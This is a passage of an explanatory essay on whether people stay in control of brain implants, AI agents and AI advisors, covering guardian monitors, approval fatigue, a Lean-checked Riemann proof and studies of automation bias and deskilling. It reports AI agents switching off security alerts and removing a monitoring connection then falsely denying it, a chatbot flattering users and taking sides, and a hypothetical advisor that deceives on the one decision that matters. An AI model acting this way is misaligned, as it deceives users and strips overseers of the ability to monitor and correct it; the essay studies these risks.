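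A second AI, the guardian model, would enforce this by checking every action the first one proposed and blocking any that broke the duties. Experts would train the guardian by scoring its decisions in simulated cases, software would monitor for gradual drift, and independent boards would review the whole system.

This should catch crude abuse. A guardian could refuse an advertiser's request for brain recordings, and auditors who could see the program's target would notice if it included a sponsor's interests.

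Slow nudging is a harder case because the guardian would examine one action at a time, and each small change in current might have a plausible medical reason. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also want the system to compare its predictions of what the user intends with what she then consciously does. This is a good way to detect misreading, but if stimulation has already changed what she wants, the predictions and the actions will agree. They also suggest that the AI should pause and explain itself when it detects confusion or pressure, but a user who is happy with her altered preference would show neither.

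Statistics could reveal the nudge, but she probably couldn't collect enough data to detect it herself. Suppose the device raises the chance that she picks a sponsor's option from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, she would have to compare about 1,565 choices made with stimulation on and as many with it off. At ten choices a day, that would take 313 days. A company with 1,000 users could collect that many choices in less than a day.

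Auditors would therefore need pooled data from many users, which the duty of confidentiality makes harder to get, and periods without stimulation, which could bring back patients' symptoms. As proposed, the scheme would probably miss a nudge of this size, but it might catch one if auditors could run experiments as well as inspect the system.

Some protections don't rely on the user's own judgment. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* recommends a range of settings approved in advance, a clinical review whenever the program goes outside it, and a record of every software version so that doctors can restore an earlier one. The range would need careful design, because a limit on voltage alone would not have protected the man in the video. The contact that made him ecstatic was running at 2.5 volts, less than the 2.8 volts he normally had on that side. Regular reports from a spouse or friend would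 also help, as they did in the study of valued characteristics.

### Who else can reach the implant?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that a developer under financial pressure could modify its own safeguards. The developer is only one of several parties with access. The hospital chooses the settings, the maker supplies updates and spare parts, and other companies supply chips and software. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a compromised chip could bias a device's output in ways that are hard to detect.

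Governments are also interested in brain interfaces. In 2018 the US military research agency DARPA asked for proposals for nonsurgical interfaces that would carry information both ways between soldiers and AI systems. Afina (2019), in *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology*, argues that users must have an unconditional power to override such systems. That power is necessary, but it protects soldiers only as long as the stimulation leaves their judgment intact and their superiors let them use the override. Governments may also want recordings of brain activity. A UN report described in dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) warns that signals from a gaming headset could one day be used as evidence against the wearer.

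An intruder might get into the device through the wireless link that doctors use, then steal recordings or change the stimulation. Security researchers call this brainjacking. It is a recognised risk, but so far no patient is known to have experienced it.

### Second Sight

The maker can also harm users if it drops the product or runs out of money. The Californian company Second Sight sold a retinal implant, the Argus II, which sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses through a small wearable computer to 60 electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making retinal implants in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, and in 2020 it nearly ran out of money and laid off most of its staff.

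Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that patients had been left without repairs or replacement parts. In November 2020, a Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, broke the wearable computer that the electrodes in his eye needed to work. The company could not help him, so he had to look elsewhere for another.

Second Sight's users could always switch the implant off, but they could not ensure that it stayed on. For someone who depends on a device, being able to keep it on may matter more. Surgeons removed an Australian woman's seizure-warning implant after the company that made it collapsed. She described this as "taking away a part of me", according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

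A device's users can be harmed even when its maker stays in business. *Beyond Innovation* (2026), a study based on 45 interviews in Greece, 19 of them with DBS patients, describes the harm that follows when a health system with little money has to maintain ageing stimulators.

New patients are about to take on similar risks. *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the startup Science Corp can now sell a retinal implant in Europe. Science Corp bought the technology after the French company that developed it became insolvent. Regulators could require makers to set aside money for repairs and to deposit their code and designs with a third party. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (2025) raises the more basic question of whether a manufacturer should keep its property rights in a device that has become part of somebody's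 body.

### What the law covers

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) proposed four rights: mental privacy, cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Mental privacy mainly concerns reading a mind, while the other three also cover attempts to change it. Lawmakers have done the most on mental privacy.

UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices that measure the nervous system and devices that modulate it, including those that write to the brain.

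Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect "brain activity and the information derived from it". The protection of brain activity could apply to stimulation, but the best-known case under the amendment was about data. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator.

In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws restrict what companies may do with recordings. They would do little to restrict a company that changed a customer's mood and kept no data. The dispute among lawmakers, companies and unions in California in August 2026 was also about data, specifically the use of brain data at work, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*

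The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos points out that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data. The same power might apply to a company that secretly nudged its customers. The MIND Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in 2025, would require the commission to study neural data and recommend rules.

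The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more say than any other federal agency over devices that write to the brain, because a maker must show that an implant is safe and effective before selling it. If the device learns, the maker must also specify which parts of its program may update themselves and which need a new authorisation. If the FDA enforced this strictly, a program could not lawfully give itself a new target. FDA approval does not, however, require the company to stay in business.

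The European Union comes closest to prohibiting manipulation through a brain device. Its AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and the Act's preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means. The ban might not cover a nudge towards a slightly worse purchase, because the harm might be too small.

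Consumer products may not have to meet the stricter medical rules. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention two sleep wearables, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband, that monitor EEG and play sounds intended to alter brain activity. The FDA generally doesn't review low-risk products sold for general wellness, even though customers can't notice what a device is doing while they sleep.

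## Do AI tools and agents that extend a person's thinking leave the person in charge?

An exocortex of external AI tools might tell its user a forgotten name through smart glasses, search years of old emails, or plan a trip and book it by voice. It can mislead her, but unlike some brain implants, it can't change her mood with an electric current, and she can stop using it without surgery. Her control depends more on how much of the work she hands over than on which device she uses.

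### Using a tool, approving steps, delegating a task

Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club wants to collect unpaid subscriptions. She could use AI as a tool, asking a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that lists the members who haven't paid, then checking the list and writing the emails herself. She could have an agent do the work but ask her to approve each step, such as opening the bank statement, editing the membership list or sending a message. Or she could delegate the whole task, telling the agent in the morning to collect the money and reading its report in the evening.

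To use the tool well, she has to know what the formula should produce, so she notices if it lists somebody who has paid. She doesn't need to know how the chatbot came up with the formula. To approve steps, she has to know what each command will do before it runs. This can be hard, because a command that deletes a spare copy of the list can look much like one that deletes the original.

If she delegates, she has to say in advance what she wants and what she would object to, such as a reminder addressed to a member who died last month. She also has to be able to judge the result. If the agent reported only that 41 members had paid, she would not know that it had threatened some of them with expulsion.

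The same AI model can work in all three ways. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a more capable agent need not be more autonomous, because developers can choose how much autonomy to give it.

### Cyborgism

In *Cyborgism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researchers Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus (2023) proposed that researchers steer language models closely instead of delegating work to them. They wanted to speed up research on making AI safe without helping to build the agents they feared. The models they had in mind only predict how a text will continue and have had no further training to act as assistants.

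Their main example was Loom, a program that shows several possible continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The user prunes the bad branches, continues from a promising one and can return to any earlier point. The model supplies ideas, but in such a "cyborg", they wrote, "the human is the only one steering".

Kees and janus had several reasons for avoiding agents. The models of the time became incoherent over long texts, had no stable goal and often made things up. AI companies wanted to fix these faults, but Kees and janus thought that fixing them to get a better research assistant would also supply what a dangerous agent lacked, and so bring closer an AI that could take control from people. They also thought that training a model to be an assistant narrowed the range of ideas it could produce, and they worried that an agent's preferences, hidden inside a neural network, would steer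 the joint thinking unnoticed.

Their claim about steering is too strong. Choosing one of eight continuations takes three bits, while a 100-word continuation contains about 500, at the same one bit per character used for the typist. Three bits may be enough if one of the eight is what the user wants, but if all eight share a slant, choosing among them won't remove it. However, the user can write her own text instead, and practice with Loom teaches her how the model tends to behave, which few people who delegate learn.

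Kees and janus expected that people would always be tempted to record how humans steer an AI and then automate the steering, and they saw this as the main threat to their plan. Most ways of making an AI more useful involve letting it do more of the steering, just as a missile hits its target more often if it can correct its own course.

AI companies have since supplied many of the missing pieces. Agents can now often complete software tasks that would take a person a day or more, and Loom-style steering is too slow for tasks this large. According to *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company's programming agent, Claude Code, writes an average of 2,400 words per prompt. A user who chose among eight branches every 100 words would have to read 19,200 words to get those 2,400. At 250 words a minute, that would take 77 minutes, compared with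 less than ten for the finished text alone.

Two training programmes for safety researchers took up cyborgism in 2023, according to the follow-up post *The Compleat Cybornaut*. Most of the posts listed on LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page date from 2023 and 2024. The idea doesn't seem to have become a common way to do research, though a list of posts is weak evidence, since people may steer models this way without writing about it.

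### Approving each step

When an agent has to ask permission, it does the work and the person consents to each action, but after enough requests people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. As with Mara and Tom, a high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. So the company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

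Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check that uses AI to review each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it let through. Adding human approval would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, or by about half a percentage point.

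Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people protecting their own work would probably do better. But the low stakes don't explain the decline during a session as easily, because they were just as low at the start. Unless people do far better on their own projects, approving each step usually gives them only nominal control.

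People look harder at plans than at permission requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A rejection may be mistaken, but it suggests that somebody has read the plan. A plan arrives before the work starts and concerns what the user wants done, whereas permission requests can arrive by the hundred in a day and often concern technical details. The treasurer would probably refuse a plan to threaten members with expulsion, but she might well approve the same threat if it appeared in the eightieth email she had to review.

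A user who turns on the automated check makes fewer decisions, but she may gain control if its rules express what she wants, because she would be controlling the agent through a policy. She can also add her own rules for actions it should always refuse. Her control is weaker if she has never looked at the rules, since Anthropic wrote the standard ones and makes both the agent and the check. The check can also fail, and it still missed 7% of simulated attacks after two weeks of testing by the safety company Apollo Research and improvements in response.

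For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves. The experiment suggests that these reviews should be rare so that people still pay attention to them.

### What people keep when they delegate

Experienced users already approve fewer of an agent's actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study from 2026, based on millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for new users.

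Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). But the figures don't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

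On complex tasks, the agent stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it. In 35% of these pauses, it offers a choice between approaches. That gives the person a real decision to make, but the agent has decided when to ask and which approaches to offer.

At first glance, people seem to stay in charge when they code with Claude. Agentic coding covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people. A model read the transcripts and attributed each important decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

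A count like this can't show which decisions mattered most, and some choices about how to carry out a plan matter more to people than the plan itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that switched off alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search. Another agent removed a monitoring connection to make a program match a reference version, then falsely denied it.

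Knowing the subject helps people direct an agent. Users whom the model rated as novices at the task reached a "verified success" (one with hard evidence, such as passing tests) in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Being a programmer mattered much less. Anthropic counts an accountant who has never used Python as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles a month-end case.

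People who delegate to an agent can often meet the condition of understanding without following every line of its work. But they need to know enough about the subject to recognise a bad result, and they may stop learning about it if the agent always does the work.

### The Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

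The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, and nobody could follow it at that speed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

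The work began rather like cyborgism, with a good deal of human steering, and ended as delegation. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he guided the pair towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this without reading it because it was a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker applies those rules mechanically, so the check doesn't depend on understanding the proof's ideas, and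 people can rely on the result without trusting Claude.

People still had to judge whether Lean had checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, shows how this can go wrong with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>

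This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. Lean still accepts it as properly written, but nobody could prove it. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. In October, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed so.

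This part was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the statement, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Other cases are harder. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, some of which no one is known to have checked carefully.

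People also had to judge the checker, since a bug in it could let a false proof through. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the Riemann proof. Two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and on no other unproved assumption.

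Williams (2026) concludes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is right as long as the statement is correct, so people had to read the statement but not the proof.

Mathematicians know what Claude proved, but so far they know little about why it is true. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", says the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight and that AI's proofs have not done so. This is a serious loss for mathematicians who want to build on the ideas,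 but the kind of higher-level check that Bainbridge described was enough for the decision to accept the theorem.

### Decisions without a proof checker

Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most important decisions in business, politics and personal life can't be tested this way.

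Suppose a city council asks an agent to make its bus network fairer. A program can check that the plan fits the budget and never schedules a bus in two places at once, but it can check fairness only after somebody decides what fairness means. One councillor may want to shorten the longest journeys, while another wants more buses for people without cars. If the council leaves the definition of fairness to the agent, the agent makes the main decision.

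If the council writes a formula instead, it may make the same kind of mistake as in the Fermat example. An agent told to reduce the average wait at bus stops could do so by closing the stops where people wait longest. The council would probably spot that trick, but it might miss a subtler one. The real effects also depend on what passengers do over several years, and the council can't rerun those years with a different network.

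A company that wants to close a shop can check the rent and the sales figures, but it has to guess whether the customers will go to its other branches or to a competitor. Someone deciding whether to move closer to an ageing parent may not know what she wants until she has thought it over, and if an agent did the thinking for her, she might never find out.

Partial checks still help. The treasurer can compare the agent's list with the bank statement, and a person needs to read the emails only to check their tone. But Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, it would be least reliable where its mistakes are hardest to detect.

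### What each level leaves to the person

| Condition | Using a tool | Approving each step | Delegating the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Strong, since the person acts | Strong on paper, but people rarely refuse | Strong for the goal, weak for the details |
| Understanding | Needs knowledge of the subject | Needs knowledge of every command | Needs a clear goal and a way to judge the result |
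| Independence | Good if the person has other sources | Weak if the agent's own account is all the person sees | Weak, unless there is an outside check |
| Stop or undo | Easy until the person acts | Possible before each step | Depends on limits set in advance and on whether the actions are reversible |
| Durability | Good, but slow work tempts people to hand over more | Poor, because attention fades | Good if automated checks do most of the work |

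Of the three ways to use AI, approving each step may give the person the least control, although it looks like the most. Delegation can give more if the person chooses the goal, the agent can't do anything irreversible, and something other than the agent checks the result. When there is no good way to check the result, using AI as a tool is safest, because the person can't make the decision without thinking about it.

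People can put down all three of these external tools, which is an advantage over implants. The woman who lost her seizure-warning implant had no such choice, but the treasurer can close her laptop and still have the club's records.

She can also compare tools. If two AIs each missed 10% of the unpaid subscriptions, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would be missed by both. But the AIs may have learned from much the same material and make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than this suggests. Checking a few names by hand gives her evidence that doesn't come from any AI.

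A club treasurer who uses an AI agent to collect subscriptions can replace it if she finds a better one or the company behind it raises its prices. Replacing it gets harder once the company's servers hold years of the agent's notes about members, or once the club has so many members that nobody could manage without the agent. She can make sure she is still able to replace it by storing the notes in her own files and collecting the subscriptions without the agent once a year.

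## What happens to judgment when people rely on AI advice every day?

Many people never let an AI agent act for them but ask a chatbot's opinion several times a day. They ask whether to see a doctor about a rash, whether to take a job, or whether they were unfair to their sister, and then decide for themselves. In theory, this type of merger leaves people fully in control, because an AI advisor can't change anything until they act on its advice.

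Relying on AI advice every day could weaken people's judgment. They might accept wrong answers, stay too close to the first answer they see, lose the skill of working things out, or gradually take on the AI's values. Experiments show clearly that people accept wrong answers, but there is little evidence so far that their values shift toward the AI's.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine's mistakes. A doctor shows it when she accepts a wrong diagnosis from a program, or when she overlooks a tumour because the program didn't mark it.

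Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and confidently argue for the tempting wrong answer on others.

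In the first of their three experiments, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the answers right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They opened the chat on only 52.8% of the questions where it was faulty, so the 14.3-point drop understates the effect of seeing wrong advice. If the chatbot made no difference when unopened, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people asked for it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

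Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as with a calculator. They count a surrender whenever someone consults the faulty chatbot and then gives its answer, which happened on 73% of the questions where people consulted it. This measure is crude, because most unaided answers were wrong too, and some of those people would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy is better evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not.

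Money and feedback helped people resist wrong advice, but only partly. In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned after every question whether they had got it right, so they could find out that the chatbot was unreliable. They rejected its wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they still got only 45.5% right when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2% on a question they had to answer without it.

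It is hard to blame people for trusting a chatbot that is usually good at puzzles. To get round this, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions that their AI could hardly ever answer. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online. Participants could always say that they didn't know.

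In one of the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones improved accuracy somewhat. Unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice people asked for, which matters because search engines now show AI summaries by default.

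The participants had no way of knowing that this AI was bad at film details, so their trust may have been reasonable. But the result is still worrying, because someone who knows she doesn't have the answer has a reason to look it up or ask a friend, and a fluent wrong answer takes that reason away.

### Starting from the AI's answer

People may also rethink an AI's answer and still end up too close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

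An AI's estimate is more informative than a number spun on a wheel, so it should have some influence on a person's judgment. But once she has seen it, she can't easily find out what she would have thought without it.

Suppose two doctors would each, on their own, estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20%, and an AI estimates it at 60%. The first doctor sees the AI's figure before making her own estimate, thinks it rather high and settles on 50%. She feels that she has corrected the AI. The second writes down 20% before looking at the AI's figure, notices the 40-point gap and goes back to the patient's records to find out why.

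A doctor who writes down her own answer before seeing the AI's advice may still give up that answer even when it is right. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes clinicians who abandoned correct first judgments after receiving wrong AI advice.

### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that experts lose their skill comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, four clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. As part of a trial, the clinics used it on randomly chosen days and switched it off on the others.

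In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

But much else had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been hurrying, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than before it was introduced. Either their skill had fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or something else was lowering the rate whether or not the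 AI was on. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. If so, they may have been trying less hard rather than losing skill, and effort should be easier to recover. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget what they had learned.

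A longer study found that adenoma detection without AI held steady. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, followed a single centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination units, and compared 4,712 colonoscopies on similar patients. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but points out that the team included developers of the AI.

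*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study, so it is too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

The case is stronger for people who are still learning, because they may never acquire a skill if the AI does the work for them. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored an average of 50%, while the others scored 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would most need to supervise an AI.

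AI can also teach. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees used a robot to practise stitching kidney wounds while an AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than other trainees after the guidance stopped. They probably learned because they made every stitch themselves, whereas an engineer can simply watch a coding assistant write the code.

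Gutoreva and colleagues argue that people have always let tools take over mental work, and that the danger lies in handing it over without deciding which judgments to keep. Some skills are not worth keeping, and a sailor with GPS can probably forget how to navigate by the stars. Losing a skill matters more if people need it to judge the AI's advice or to manage without it. Scientific American mentions accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than a decade and found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

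### Taking on the advisor's values

A doctor who loses her skill at finding adenomas will eventually miss some that somebody else finds, so she can learn that her skill has declined. Someone whose values have drifted towards her AI advisor's has no similar way to notice, because she judges the results by her new values.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this risk, used Anthropic's AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with its chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. It measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come away with false beliefs, moral judgments that weren't really their own, or a plan that went against their values. The models rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, because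 rating everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only in severe cases.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the worst cases, people repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or what they should say. Claude called their partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing one side of the story, and wrote messages for them to send. Some users who sent such messages immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

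Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of AI distorting a person's moral judgments. They were unlikely to find one, because they saw one conversation at a time and relied on users to report the harm. Suppose each conversation moved a person 1% of the remaining distance towards the AI's view of what a good life is. No single conversation would look alarming, but after 100 conversations she would have moved 63% of the way (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Nobody has measured the real rate, which might be close to zero. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same people for months, with a comparison group that did not use AI.

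Even if people's values do shift, they may not shift towards the AI's. When Claude risked giving people false beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already thought. An advisor like this would leave a person more convinced of her first opinion, and she might feel that she was thinking independently.

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe. A company that trains its AI to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Between late 2024 and late 2025, such conversations also became a larger share of those that users rated, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why.

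### When overriding makes things worse

People could respond by overriding their advisors more often, but if they do so without distinguishing good advice from bad, they only add mistakes, as with Tom's random rejections.

Suppose an advisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right. Someone who follows all of the advice also gets 95 right. Someone who overrides 10% of it at random gets 86 right on average, keeping 85.5 of the 95 right answers and correcting 0.5 of the five wrong ones. A more skilful person might correct half of the errors and wrongly override only one right answer, averaging 96.5 right, which is better than the advisor.

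If a better version of the AI gets 99 out of 100 right, the same skill lowers her score. Catching half of the errors now gains her only 0.5 answers on average, because the AI makes just one, while overriding one good answer in 95 loses her 1.04. She gets about 98.5 right, fewer than if she had agreed with everything.

| Advisor's accuracy | Follows everything | Overrides 10% at random | Catches half the errors, overrides 1 good answer in 95 |
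|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

In general, if *p* is the advisor's accuracy, *h* the share of its errors that the person catches and *f* the share of its good answers that she wrongly overrides, her overrides help only when

*h* / *f* > *p* / (1 − *p*)

For the skilful person, *h*/*f* is 0.5 ÷ (1/95), or 47.5. The right-hand side is 19 for an advisor that is 95% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. She stops being useful once the advisor is more than about 97.9% accurate.

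This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. In 10,000 decisions with the better advisor, she would catch 50 errors and spoil about 104 good answers. That would still be worthwhile if the average error she caught did more than about twice as much harm as the average error she caused.

It also assumes the errors are accidents. An AI with aims of its own, or with a sponsor, could give honest advice on 99 ordinary questions and mislead its user on the one that mattered. It would still be 99% accurate, and that record would give the user a reason to stop checking. Even an honest mistake can spread if enough people rely on the same system. An expert commenting on the Polish study for the Science Media Centre noted that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

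A person who suspects an error can seek a second opinion instead of simply obeying or overruling the advisor. With the better advisor, the skilful person doubts roughly 1.5 answers in every 100. If she passed those answers to a colleague who judged nine in ten of them correctly, accuracy would rise from 99% to 99.3%. Her doubts are useful as long as they lead to a second look instead of an immediate override.

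### The case for deferring

In medicine, AI advisors can already be much better than the people they advise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that the company published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The company's AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

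A physician might disagree with such an AI about a very hard case. If their mistakes were unrelated, only the AI would be right in 53% of cases (0.83 × 0.64) and only the physician in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). When just one of them was right, it would be the AI nine times out of ten. The physician would need a specific reason to trust her own judgment over the AI's, such as something she had noticed in the patient that the AI hadn't been told. She would also have to explain herself if she overruled the AI and was wrong, whereas following it would give her an excuse.

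Hospitals have similar reasons to use AI for colonoscopies, regardless of what happened in Poland. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 examinations at American veterans' hospitals. At the hospitals that received an AI device, the share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while at the others it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%.

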